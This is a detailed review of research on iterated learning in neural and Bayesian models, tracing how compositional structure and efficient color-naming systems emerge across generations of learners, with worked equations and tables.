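If a word never appears in training, more practice cannot recover it, and even a learner with a perfect memory has to generalize. With early stopping, the training data is complete, but the network passes on only what it learns first. Early stopping therefore relies on the network's learning bias, and its effect fades as training goes on.

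Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, also limit training time instead of data. They explain that the original models assumed a learner that generalizes systematically from a few examples, which neural networks cannot yet do. Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*. They write that in most deep-learning versions, the bottleneck limits how much information the student can get from the examples, not how many examples it sees.

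### An earlier test with numbers

Networks do not always prefer systematic languages. Several of the same researchers had already tried iterated learning on quantities in *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2019). In that game, the speaker describes a bag of up to five objects of type A and up to five of type B, and the listener picks it out from 15 bags. Messages have at most two characters, from an alphabet of ten. A compositional language could use one character for the number of As and the other for the number of Bs.

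The researchers presented the same bags in three formats: the two numbers as separate groups of digits, a picture of the objects, and an unordered collection of individual objects that the network had to count. Pairs of networks that only played the game did not develop a compositional language in any format. With iterated learning, topographic similarity kept rising when the input was the two numbers or a picture, but no compositional language developed from the unordered collections.

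Guo and colleagues then measured how quickly new networks learned different languages. With the unordered collections, listeners learned a compositional code more slowly than the codes that pairs had invented by themselves, so compositional codes had no speed advantage for iterated learning to amplify. The researchers conclude that iterated learning produces compositional languages only when listeners learn them in fewer steps than the alternatives.

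The evidence is thin, with only 35 or 36 meanings and one reported run per condition, although Guo and colleagues saw little variation in exploratory runs. *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (Guo, 2019), the thesis behind this paper, reports that iterated learning raised topographic similarity somewhat for unordered collections, so the obstacle may weaken the effect without preventing it. The thesis also reports that the invented codes worked for unseen collections, even though people would not call them compositional.

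The color and shape game gives networks the most favorable of these input formats. It encodes color and shape in separate groups of numbers, so the input already contains the categories that a compositional language needs. The human participants had a similar advantage, because the moving shapes they saw were built from a grid of features.

### Does a systematic language help with new objects?

Across NIL runs with randomly chosen training times, topographic similarity and accuracy on unseen objects correlated at 0.93. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence of a link between compositionality and generalization. However, some of the networks had trained for far too short a time. A speaker that has learned almost nothing will have an unsystematic language and will also do badly on new objects, so differences in training time alone could produce much of the correlation.

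In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) compared runs that differed only in their random starting weights. They used no generations, and the listener had to reconstruct the whole object instead of choosing among candidates. Objects had two to four attributes with 4 to 100 values each, and they withheld a tenth of the combinations for testing. They kept only runs that had mastered the training objects.

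More compositional codes did significantly better on new objects in only four of the 141 tested combinations of world size and message format. Chance alone could produce about that many, given three measures of compositionality and a significance threshold of 1 percent. In a world with two attributes of 100 values each, codes that were more than 98 percent accurate on new objects had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64.

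One such code shows how a network can generalize even when each symbol doesn't consistently encode one attribute. In its three-symbol messages, the third symbol mostly gives the first attribute and the second symbol mostly gives the second attribute, but both are sometimes ambiguous. The first symbol resolves the ambiguity and can refer to either attribute. When the researchers scrambled the first two symbols, the listener still identified the first attribute from the third symbol 89 percent of the time. When they scrambled only the second symbol, the listener always identified the first attribute correctly.

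The size of the world probably explains part of the conflict. Codes that generalized appeared only in worlds of at least 625 objects, and the color and shape game has 64. In a small world, a network can memorize every object, so it fails on new combinations unless something forces the language to be regular. In a large world, each color occurs with so many shapes that the network learns to treat color and shape separately, whether or not its messages look regular.

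Galke and Raviv blame topographic similarity for the missing correlation, but Chaabouni and colleagues also measured whether each position in the message stands for a single attribute, and found no correlation with that either. This measure has a similar weakness, because interchangeable symbols also lower its score. High scores on it did predict success, however. Of the codes that scored above 0.5, 90 percent handled new objects well, compared with only 11 percent for topographic similarity, the measure on which the NIL results rest.

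Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, question whether compositional languages are inherently easier to learn. They wrote two languages by hand for objects with two attributes, each a number from 1 to 31. In the first language, each symbol gave one of the numbers. In the second, the symbols gave the difference and the sum of the two numbers, wrapping around at 31. Listeners that had to recover the original numbers learned the first language in about 5 passes through the data and the second in about 20. When listeners had to output the difference and the sum instead, they learned the second language faster, and the ranking by accuracy on new objects also reversed. A language is therefore easy to learn when its parts match what the listener has to produce.

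Chaabouni and colleagues nevertheless confirmed the claim that matters most for iterated learning, that new listeners learn more compositional codes faster. They froze trained speakers and taught their codes to new listeners. Compositionality correlated with learning speed at 0.87 for listeners built like the original ones and 0.35 for a simpler type of network. They suggest that compositional structure might first arise by chance and then persist because it is easy to pass on. Transmission has a larger role in NIL, where repeated learning also produces the structure.

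### Preserving a language instead of inventing one

The results of 2019 and 2020 come from very small worlds and networks, and researchers have since applied the method to other problems and questioned why it works. Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, regard NIL as one case of a wider pattern in which a network partly forgets and then learns again. They trained a speaker on 32 objects, half with messages from a compositional language and half with shuffled ones, then erased or randomized some of its weights. Either way, the speaker lost more of the shuffled messages than of the compositional ones. If this also happens in full chains, a reset followed by a short learning phase filters out irregular messages because the speaker forgets them first.

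Lu and colleagues used the same filter to protect an existing language. When researchers train networks on human text and then reward them only for completing a task, the language drifts. "Is it a cat?" may shrink to "is cat?", and words may change their meaning. In their method, seeded iterated learning, a copy of the student network becomes the teacher, trains on the task for a while and produces examples. The student learns from these examples for a limited time and keeps its weights from one generation to the next instead of starting again at random.

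The main test was a translation game. One network translated French into English, another translated that English into German, and the reward depended only on the German. Lu and colleagues scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference on a scale from 0 to 100. Ordinary training improved the German by 11.3 points but made the English 10.2 points worse. With seeded iterated learning, the German improved by 12.6 points and the English kept its original score. When the researchers stopped seeded iterated learning partway and returned to ordinary training, the English immediately began to deteriorate.

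In a simpler game with 3,125 objects, long training did the expected damage only when the student learned to match the teacher's full probabilities for every possible word, not when it learned from the teacher's chosen messages. How much passes through a bottleneck thus depends on what the student copies as well as for how long. A follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found that the students still assigned too little probability to real human text, and combined the method with continued training on human data.

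### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Elberg and colleagues applied iterated learning to two collections of images that vary in six or seven features, such as the color of the floor or the position of a robot arm. The collections contain 480,000 and about a million combinations of these features. The listener has to reconstruct the image from the speaker's message. The usual form of iterated learning, in which a new speaker copies the old one's messages, barely helped. Topographic similarity was 0.257 on the first collection, compared with 0.244 without generations, and 0.135 on the second, compared with 0.133.

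They then changed what the new speaker copies. The old listener stays fixed, and the new speaker may send any message from which that listener reconstructs the same image as before. This lets the speaker find a different and possibly simpler code. Topographic similarity reached 0.283 and 0.156. Two further changes rewarded informative early symbols and pushed messages apart, and the full version scored 0.292 and 0.153. These gains held up over ten runs but are small next to the rise to 0.94 in the world of 64 objects.

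In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, Kaszyński (2026) replaced only the listeners, as several earlier experiments had done. Networks watched videos of balls on a ramp and used two symbols from an alphabet of five to communicate how bouncy and how slippery the balls were. With regular replacement, 54 percent of 80 runs produced a code with one symbol for each property, compared with 20 percent without replacement. These codes were slightly more accurate on unseen combinations, at 79.3 percent against 75.9. The correlation between structure and accuracy was 0.43, well below the 0.93 of Ren and colleagues but clearly above zero.

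The game may also remove ambiguity less reliably than the early results suggested. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026), a speaker sees examples of a rule for transforming a grid and sends eight symbols to a listener network, which has to apply the rule to a new grid. When training mixed simple and complex rules from the start, speakers that learned only from reward sent nearly the same message for every rule. Once the messages carry no information, the listener ignores them, so varying them doesn't increase the reward. Introducing the simple rules first prevented this problem, as did an extra reward for informative messages. NIL may avoid it because its first speaker copies random messages, which already differ from one object to the next.

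All of these games present their objects about equally often, but human languages have a few very common words and many rare ones. De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026) ran iterated learning with unequal frequencies in *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*. When the frequencies applied to the parts of meanings instead of to whole meanings, the language no longer passed reliably from one generation to the next.

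## Learning biases in Bayesian chains and linear networks

Ren and colleagues argued that a small preference for systematic languages adds up over the generations, but they could not guarantee this for their networks. With simpler learners, researchers can calculate where a chain ends up. They can also use these calculations to test an objection Kirby discusses, that the programmers of the early simulations had built compositional structure into the learning algorithms and repeated transmission merely revealed it.

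### Learners who sample from their beliefs

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied chains of learners who reason by Bayes' rule. Before hearing any data, a learner gives every possible language h a prior probability P(h). After hearing data d, the learner revises it to the posterior probability

P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d).

Here P(d | h) is the probability that a speaker of h would produce d, and P(d) is the average of that probability over all languages, weighted by their priors. Learners need more evidence to adopt a language with a low prior, so the prior expresses a learning bias precisely. This bias need not be innate or specific to language. Griffiths and Kalish include limited memory and knowledge from other domains among its possible sources.

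Take two languages, A with a prior of 0.6 and B with a prior of 0.4. Each learner hears one utterance, which points to the speaker's own language 90 percent of the time and to the other language 10 percent of the time. After an utterance that points to A, the posterior probability of A is

(0.9 · 0.6) / (0.9 · 0.6 + 0.1 · 0.4) = 0.931.

After an utterance that points to B, the posterior probability of A is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36) = 0.143. The learner then samples a language, choosing A with its posterior probability, and speaks it to the next learner.

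If the previous speaker used A, the learner also ends up with A with probability 0.9 · 0.931 + 0.1 · 0.143 = 0.852. If the previous speaker used B, the learner switches to A with probability 0.1 · 0.931 + 0.9 · 0.143 = 0.222. The probability p of finding A in the chain stops changing when

p = 0.852p + 0.222(1 − p),

which gives p = 0.60, the prior of A. In a chain that starts with B, the probability of A is 0.22 in the first generation, 0.36 in the second and 0.54 in the fifth.

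The same holds for any number of languages. Suppose that the languages in one generation have the probabilities of the prior. Their speakers then produce each set of data with probability P(d), and the probability of language h in the next generation, summed over all possible data, is

Σ P(h | d) · P(d) = Σ P(d | h) · P(h) = P(h).

Once the chain matches the prior, it therefore stays there. Griffiths and Kalish also show that a chain reaches this state from any starting point, provided that every language can eventually turn into every other. If learners in the example could always identify the right language from the utterances, the first language would never change.

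Convergence to the prior seems to support the sceptic, because the transmission bottleneck has no effect on the outcome. A learner who hears three utterances instead of one keeps A with probability 0.958 and switches from B to A with probability 0.062. The extra data slow the chain down, but A's long-run share is still 0.60. Griffiths and Kalish found the same in simulations with 260 languages. Compositional languages were common if they shared half of the prior probability and rare if they shared 1 percent, whether learners heard one utterance or ten.

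People can behave this way too. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Kalish and colleagues in which participants learned a relation between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. The chains settled on a rising straight line within one to four generations, whatever relation they started with. Psychologists now use such chains to measure people's priors, and *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) reports that researchers have done the same with language models.

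### Learners who pick the most probable language

*Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, 2007) models learners who always pick the language with the highest posterior probability, which gives them the best chance of matching the previous speaker. With this change in how learners choose, the bottleneck again affected the results.

For example, suppose half of all utterances fit A and B equally well, while the rest still point to the right language 90 percent of the time. After an utterance that fits both, a sampler chooses A 60 percent of the time, but a learner who picks the more probable language always chooses A. If all learners pick the more probable language, children of A speakers keep A with probability 0.95, and children of B speakers switch to A with probability 0.55. In the long run, 92 percent of speakers use A (0.55 / (0.55 + 0.05)),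 compared with 60 percent in a chain of samplers.

Any prior for A between 0.5 and 0.9 gives A the same 92 percent share, because these learners use the prior only to decide which language is more probable. If every utterance points to one language or the other, they choose that language, and A's share falls to 50 percent. The bias therefore matters when the data leave the choice open, which happens more often when learners hear few utterances.

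Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths worked through a larger case in an earlier conference paper of the same title. Their languages express four meanings, each with one of four classes. A class can be a way of forming the past tense, so a fully regular language still gives every verb its own past-tense form. Learners slightly prefer languages that reuse a class. The share of each type of language, shown below, is the probability of one language of that type multiplied by the number of such languages.

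| Classes of the four meanings | Number of languages | Prior | 10 examples | 6 examples | 3 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 4 | 2% | 58% | 70% | 84% |
| Three the same | 48 | 21% | 36% | 27% | 16% |
| Two pairs | 36 | 15% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| One pair, two others | 144 | 53% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| All different | 24 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fully regular languages make up 2 percent of the prior but 84 percent of the outcome, and the increase is larger when learners receive fewer examples. Kirby's lecture slides, *Simulating Language*, show that strong and weak prior preferences for regularity lead to equally strong regularity in the final languages.

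A bias must exist, since Dowman and colleagues found no preference for any language when all languages had the same prior probability. But we can infer little about the strength of that bias from the strength of the universal it produces. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths add that natural selection cannot easily act on differences in bias that do not affect the language.

It is still an open empirical question whether people sample a language from the posterior or choose the most probable one. In *Natural Selection for Communication Favours the Cultural Evolution of Linguistic Structure*, Smith and Kirby modeled the biological evolution of the two strategies and found that selection favors choosing the most probable language when speakers need to coordinate.

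Even samplers do not converge to the prior if they learn from several people. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, simulated large populations in which each utterance a learner heard could come from a different speaker. With a prior of 0.6 for one of two languages, an error rate of 5 percent and three utterances per learner, a population that started evenly divided ended with 98.3 percent of its members using the favored language. With a prior of 0.51, 97.8 percent did. Two utterances for A and one for B favor A by 19 to 1, so learners go with the majority far more often than its size warrants. If fewer than about 45 percent of the population started with the favored language, the other language became dominant. These learners assume that everything they hear comes from one language, and Smith acknowledges that learners who recognized a mixture might behave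 differently.

### From probabilities to networks

Griffiths and Kalish note that training a neural network can also count as picking the most probable hypothesis, so networks should be able to magnify a bias too. Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2021), in *Monotone Quantifiers Emerge via Iterated Learning*, tested this with words such as "some" and "more than three". These words are monotone, meaning that if "more than three students passed" is true, it stays true when another student passes. This does not hold for "an even number of students passed". Networks learn monotone words more easily. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) reports that in chains of 300 generations of ten small networks each, random words became almost perfectly monotone across many bottleneck sizes and training times.

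But nobody wrote a prior into those networks, so the simulations show that the bias grows without explaining where it comes from. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, derived the source of the bias for linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly. In a linear network, every output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The input describes a meaning, the output is a signal made of continuous numbers, and the network's weights are its language. Each generation starts from small random weights and trains on the whole data set for a fixed number of steps. Its outputs become the next generation's targets.

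The calculation relies on splitting the data into patterns. Jarvis and colleagues use an example with two animals and two plants. All four items grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item also has one property of its own. We can write this as a table of ones and zeros, with a column for each item and a row for each property. A mathematical operation, singular value decomposition, breaks such a table into separate patterns and gives each a strength, its singular value. For this table the results are

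- 2.65 for what all four items have in common,
- 1.73 for the contrast between animals and plants,
- 1 for the difference between the two animals, and 1 for the difference between the two plants.

A pattern is strong when it involves many items and properties. The patterns are independent in a linear network, so researchers can track each with a single number, π, which measures how strongly the network has learned it so far.

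### Why one layer loses the whole language

In a network with one layer of weights, the learned strength after training time t is

π(t) = (λ/δ) · (1 − e^(−δt/τ)) + π₀ · e^(−δt/τ).

λ is the strength of the link between input and output in the data, and δ is how much the inputs vary along the pattern. The starting strength π₀ is close to zero, τ sets the speed of training, and π would reach λ/δ with unlimited time. The exponent contains δ but not λ, so the network learns strong and weak patterns at the same relative speed if their inputs vary equally.

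In the next generation, the strength the previous network reached replaces λ/δ as the target. If training stops when each pattern reaches 90 percent of its target, every pattern keeps 90 percent of its strength per generation, and about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰) is left after ten generations. After enough generations, every pattern returns to π₀, the strength in an untrained network. Jarvis and colleagues compare this with convergence to the prior, because the small starting weights act like a prior belief that there is no language.

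### Why strong patterns last in a deeper network

A second layer of weights does not allow a linear network to represent anything new, but it changes how the network learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, had already shown that deep linear networks learn stronger patterns sooner. The learned strength is now

π(t) = (λ/δ) / [1 + (λ/(δπ₀) − 1) · e^(−2λt/τ)].

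This time λ is in the exponent. Each layer changes in proportion to the other layer's weights, so a pattern stays near zero while both layers' weights are small and then rises quickly, with strong patterns rising first. A network learning the example treats both plants alike for a while, much as children who have learned "nicest" say "goodest".

The table tracks two patterns, with starting strengths of 1 and 0.5, using these formulas with δ = 1 and π₀ = 0.001. Training stops at 90 percent in the one-layer network and at t = 8τ in the two-layer network.

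| Generation | One layer, strong | One layer, weak | Two layers, strong | Two layers, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

In the two-layer network, when a pattern ends one generation slightly weaker, the network also starts learning it later in the next, so its decline accelerates. The network nearly finishes learning the strong pattern before training ends, so that pattern loses only about 0.01 percent in the first generation. Because training never quite reaches the target, the formula implies that the strong pattern would also collapse, but only after several hundred generations.

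Stopping a single network at the right moment does not give the same result. At t = 5τ, the strong pattern in the example is 96 percent complete, but the weak one has already reached 23 percent of its target. Jarvis and colleagues prove that no single stopping time is guaranteed to separate the patterns in general, but that enough generations will. They also calculate the number of layers that separates the patterns best, about 15 for a starting strength of 0.001.

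### Descriptions and proper names

Strong patterns are not necessarily compositional, so Jarvis and colleagues built data in which a network can use either compositional or non-compositional patterns. Each object has several two-valued features, such as small or large, and its own identifying number. Its signal has one descriptive part for each feature the language expresses, plus a unique name. A network can therefore learn to describe objects by their features, as in "the small red square", or it can memorize an arbitrary name for each object.

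The simulated case has eight objects with three features, two of which the signal describes. The two patterns that link a described feature to its part of the signal have a strength of 1.94, the pattern for the third feature has 1.12, and the five that only distinguish individual objects have 0.87. Jarvis and colleagues prove that the strengths always come in this order, however many features the objects have and however prominent the names are.

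Over ten generations, the two-layer network lost the weakest patterns and kept the other two kinds, while the one-layer network lost strength in all of them. If the pattern for the third feature also disappears, the eight objects form four pairs, and the two objects in each pair share a signal. The network still produces numbers in the part of the signal reserved for names, but they only repeat the description. A similar loss left the first human chains with a few words for 27 pictures.

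The network never learns to ignore the identifying numbers in its input. The formulas of Jarvis and colleagues imply that, in the world of eight objects, the features supply only 40 percent of each descriptive part of the signal. The identifying number supplies the other 60 percent, which would be missing for an object the network had never seen. Iterated learning cannot correct this, because each generation changes the signals but not the inputs.

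Larger worlds reduce the problem. With ten features and 1,024 objects, the share of the identifying numbers falls to about 1 percent if they are as prominent as before. Each feature now occurs in 512 objects, while each identifying number still occurs in only one, so the network learns almost entirely from the features. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that a large enough vocabulary favors systematic codes, even though iterated learning by itself cannot remove irregular inputs. This loosely fits the finding of Chaabouni and colleagues that codes for new combinations appeared only in worlds of at least 625 objects, though their networks were nonlinear and received no identifying numbers.

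### What the models leave to the game

The deep linear network suggests why Ren and colleagues' speakers learned the regular part of a language before its exceptions, and why an intermediate training time worked best. The Bayesian chains explain why the numeric experiment with unordered collections failed. Its networks had no bias toward compositional codes for repeated learning to magnify.

The explanation is only an analogy, because the speakers in the naming game were nonlinear networks that sent discrete letters. Jarvis and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold for discrete signals too because, they argue, learners need few examples to pick up the compositional part. Their result for one-layer networks seems less likely to carry over. If every pattern shrinks by the same factor, the strongest letter remains the strongest, and a speaker that sends that letter passes the language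 on intact.

The linear model also cannot invent signals, because it can only keep or lose patterns in the first data set. Neural iterated learning, in contrast, began with random messages. These contain some weak regularities by chance, and early stopping may strengthen them, but the linear model does not show that they would grow into a complete system.

Neither the Bayesian chains nor the linear networks include a listener who has to understand the message. Griffiths and Kalish give an equation for whole populations in which languages that communicate better could spread faster, but they solve it only for the case in which all languages communicate equally well. In the linear networks, the stopping time determines which distinctions survive. If training stops slightly too early, the network loses useful distinctions along with useless ones, and nothing in the model restores them.

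In the game, the reward pushes speakers to restore such distinctions, so the stopping time can be much less exact. Consistent with this, Ren and colleagues' networks scored highly across a twentyfold range of training times.

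## Color names from generations and communication together

Color names allow a stricter test than the 64 objects in the naming game, because linguists have recorded how speakers of many languages divide up the same set of colors. Ren and colleagues had no such record for their objects, so they could only measure how systematic their networks' languages were. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems*, adapted NIL to color names and compared the results with color naming in 110 human languages. They also ran the generations and the communication game separately.

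### The World Color Survey

The languages come from the World Color Survey. Researchers showed 330 color chips to speakers of 110 languages, all from non-industrial societies. The chips cover 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten shades from white through gray to black. Speakers named every chip and chose the best example of each name.

Languages differ a great deal in how they name colors, but they share some patterns. If a language has only three color names, one usually covers light colors, another dark colors and the third reddish ones (Xu, Dowman and Griffiths, 2013, *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*). Linguists have long debated where these patterns come from.

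Carlsson and colleagues measured how different two colors are using CIELAB, a three-dimensional space that approximates human color vision. One coordinate is lightness, and the other two run roughly from green to red and from blue to yellow. Colors that are close together in this space look similar to people, though the match is imperfect. Xu and colleagues avoided CIELAB in their analysis partly because its psychological validity is disputable.

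### Complexity and accuracy

A language with many color names is more precise than a language with few, but takes more effort to learn and use. In 2018 Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues measured this tradeoff with the Information Bottleneck (IB) principle. In their model, a speaker has a slightly blurred color in mind, so nearby colors also get some probability. The speaker says a word, and the listener uses it to estimate the color.

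Complexity is the number of bits a word carries about what the speaker has in mind. With m for the speaker's mental representation and w for the word, it is

I(M; W) = Σ p(m) · q(w | m) · log₂ [q(w | m) / q(w)],

where p(m) is how often speakers need to express m, q(w | m) is the probability that they use w for it, and q(w) is how often they use w overall. Accuracy, I(W; U), is the number of bits the word carries about the actual color U.

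Suppose there are four equally common colors in a row, A, B, C and D. The speaker's mental representation puts 80 percent of the probability on the intended color and splits the rest among its immediate neighbors. The formulas then give these values in bits:

| Naming system | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One name for all four | 0 | 0 |
| One name for A and B, another for C and D | 1 | 0.76 |
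| One name for A and C, another for B and D | 1 | 0.31 |
| Four names | 2 | 1.17 |

The two systems with two names are equally complex, but the one that groups neighboring colors is more than twice as accurate. Going from two names to four adds another bit of complexity but only 0.41 bits of accuracy, because the speaker's blurred idea of the color limits how much any word can convey.

An efficient system has the greatest accuracy possible for its complexity. Formally, it minimizes

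F = I(M; W) − β · I(W; U),

where β sets how much accuracy matters. Each value of β has its own best systems, and together they form a curve that no naming system can exceed. The inefficiency ε of a system is the smallest value, over all β, of the gap between its F and the lowest possible F, divided by β. Compared with an optimal system of the same complexity, ε is simply the accuracy the system lacks.

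A language that uses the same name for every color is perfectly efficient by this definition, because no system with zero complexity can have any accuracy. An efficient language is therefore not necessarily useful, so researchers also have to check whether its complexity resembles that of human languages, which ranges from 0.84 to 2.65 bits in the survey. For comparison, a language with six equally common names and sharp boundaries would have a complexity of log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. Complexity is lower if some names are used more than others or speakers disagree about which name to use.

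Another measure, gNID, compares two naming systems directly. For systems with sharp boundaries it equals

1 − I(W; V) / max[H(W), H(V)],

where W and V are the names that the two systems give to the same color and H is the entropy of the names. It ignores the names themselves and depends only on which colors go together. The two-name systems in the table have a gNID of 1, because knowing a color's name in one says nothing about its name in the other. If a language groups A with B and C with D, and another differs only in having separate names for A and B, the gNID is 1 − 1/1.5 = 0.33.

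### Efficient systems that no language uses

Zaslavsky and colleagues had found that human color naming systems are close to the efficiency limit, and that the optimal systems often resemble those of real languages. Carlsson and colleagues asked whether efficient systems always look human. They generated 800 random systems with 3 to 10 names, all within the human range of complexity. Each name had a randomly chosen chip as its center, and chips closer to that center in CIELAB space were more likely to have that name.

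All of these systems came close to the limit, and they tended to be more efficient than the human languages. Yet 38 percent had a gNID of at least 0.29 to the most similar language in the survey. Carlsson and colleagues took this threshold from three examples they chose to illustrate dissimilar systems, so the percentage depends on that choice. The dissimilar systems were, if anything, slightly more efficient than those resembling human languages.

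Efficiency alone therefore can't explain why human languages divide colors as they do. This also helps explain a 2021 finding by Chaabouni and colleagues, who trained pairs of networks to tell colors apart by communicating. The networks' color names were highly efficient but did not always resemble human ones.

### A reward for near misses

The networks in the color experiment each have a single hidden layer of 25 units. The speaker receives a chip's three CIELAB coordinates and chooses one of the available names. The listener receives the name and chooses one of the 330 chips. Each message is a single symbol, so the language cannot be compositional and can vary only in which colors share a name.

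Each generation goes through the three phases of NIL, with 1,000 training steps at a time. In the transmission phase, the speaker names 300 chips for its successor, drawn at random with replacement. The successor would see about 60 percent of all chips if each were equally likely, but it sees fewer because the draws follow an estimate of how often people need to talk about each color. With 50 examples per step, a new speaker goes through its 300 chip-name pairs more than 160 times, so the transmission bottleneck probably depends more on missing examples and less on early stopping than in the object game.

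The reward is also different. In the object game, the listener's choice was either right or wrong. The color game uses a graded reward that Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues introduced in 2020,

r = exp(−0.001 · d²),

where d is the CIELAB distance between the speaker's color and the listener's choice. An exact match earns 1. A choice 10 units away earns 0.90, one 30 units away earns 0.41, and one 50 units away earns 0.08. A much larger constant than 0.001 would turn this into an all-or-nothing reward, and a constant of 0 would reward every answer equally.

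Because its reward is graded, the color game favors languages that give similar colors the same name. If a name covers three equally common colors in a line, each 20 units from the next, a listener who always picks the middle one earns 0.78 on average. If the colors are 80 units apart, the best possible choice earns only 0.33. An all-or-nothing reward would give 0.33 in both cases. The reward in the object game, by contrast, did not depend on how systematic the messages were.

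The experiment therefore builds human perception into both the speaker's input and the reward. But the random systems also used CIELAB distances, and many of them looked unlike any human language, so the color space alone does not determine the result.

### Generations alone, communication alone, and both

Carlsson and colleagues ran the full algorithm 100 times for each number of available names from 3 to 10, and another 100 times with 100 names. The first speaker always learned from random names. A run stopped after 250 generations, or earlier if complexity and accuracy had changed by less than 0.1 bits over the last ten generations.

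The final systems were highly efficient, with a median inefficiency of 0.07, compared with 0.09 for the random systems. They also tended to resemble a human language more closely than the random systems did. Their complexity stayed within the human range in every run, even when the networks had 100 names available, which would have allowed a complexity of up to 6.6 bits.

To test generations alone, the researchers removed the listener and the game, so each speaker learned only from the names its predecessor produced. These systems were also quite efficient, but many were simpler than any in the survey. About 6 percent had a single name for all colors. One of the four human chains that passed on words for triangles without communicating also came to use a single word for all of them.

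The test of communication alone stopped after one generation, repeating the experiment by Kågebäck and colleagues. A single pair played the game and taught no successors. The resulting systems were more informative, but their complexity extended well above the human range. The reward does not penalize extra names, and without successors, nothing filters out distinctions that are hard to learn from a sample.

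The pattern matches that of the 2015 experiment with human pairs, except that here combining generations with communication produces a moderate number of compact categories instead of a compositional language.

However, Carlsson and colleagues compared the three versions on complexity and accuracy. They used gNID to show that the combined version resembles human languages, not to rank all three. The balance may also depend on their settings. A stricter reward or a longer game would probably favor more names, while passing on fewer examples would favor fewer names. They tried only one set of values in their main experiment, and say they do not know which features of the process are essential.

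### Starting from unusual systems

Random starting names have no structure, so chains that begin with them can't show whether the process favors human-like systems over other efficient ones. Carlsson and colleagues therefore also started chains from the 302 random systems that were efficient but unlike any human language.

On average, the gNID to the closest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, while median inefficiency fell only slightly, from 0.09 to 0.07. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison because the chains moved toward human languages even though they had little efficiency left to gain. An average of 0.25 is still far from a perfect match.

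Languages with three color names provide another test, because the most efficient three-name system differs from the ones people use. Carlsson and colleagues found that their three-name systems formed two clusters. The larger one corresponded reasonably well to three-name languages in the survey, such as Nafaanra in Ghana, and the smaller one resembled the theoretical optimum. The researchers suggest that the human pattern is near-optimal and easier for cultural evolution to reach than the optimum.

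With four names, 93 percent of the systems fell into a cluster that matched both the optimum and a human language. The other 7 percent had separate names for blue and green but no clear name for dark colors, a combination that does not occur in the survey. With five or six names, all clusters matched human languages fairly well. The simulation and the efficiency principle clearly disagree only with three names, so that case is suggestive but not enough to settle which is the better explanation.

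### Why convex categories are not enough

Another explanation requires neither generations nor communication. A category is convex if every color between two of its members also belongs to it. Human color categories are nearly convex in CIELAB space. In 2020, Shane Steinert-Threlkeld and Jakub Szymanik showed that neural networks learn convex color categories more easily than non-convex ones, and argued that this ease of learning explains why human categories are nearly convex.

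They measure a category's convexity by taking the smallest convex region around it and calculating the share of chips in that region that belong to the category. If a name covers 40 chips and the region around them contains 50, its convexity is 0.8. A language's score is the average over its names, weighted by the number of chips each covers.

Carlsson and colleagues compared the human languages with their random systems and with artificial systems that divided the chips into equal blocks by hue alone. All three kinds were highly convex, the hue-based systems slightly more so than the human languages. A new speaker network also generalized about equally well from a sample of each kind. But many of the random systems did not resemble human languages, and the hue-based systems were not especially efficient.

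Convexity therefore does not distinguish human color systems from many others. But the learning test covered only one generation, and the Bayesian chains showed that repeated learning can magnify a very small bias. Equal results after one generation do not rule out a meaningful difference after 250.

Communication can even make categories less convex. In *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025), networks first learned English color names from human data and then played a referential game. Their names drifted from human usage, and they sometimes used unexpected words such as "gray". *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (Zhang, Ürker and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the resulting categories were highly non-convex, although the networks communicated well. The game also increased the number of color words the speakers used, which fits the high complexity of the communication-only systems.

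In that game the listener chooses among three chips, so a name only has to distinguish the target from the other two. Carlsson and colleagues' listener chooses among all 330 chips and earns a partial reward for near misses, which favors compact categories more directly. The referential game also had no new generations. Zhang and colleagues made the categories more convex by having each speaker play with 5 or 30 listeners in turn, but those speakers used fewer words. The most human-like systems came from combining many listeners with moderate extra training on rare color words.

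### Does learning favor simple or informative categories?

The chains without communication produced color-naming systems that were too simple, yet quite informative for their complexity. Either learners prefer informative categories to begin with, or the informativeness is a side effect of something else. Researchers have debated the same question about people.

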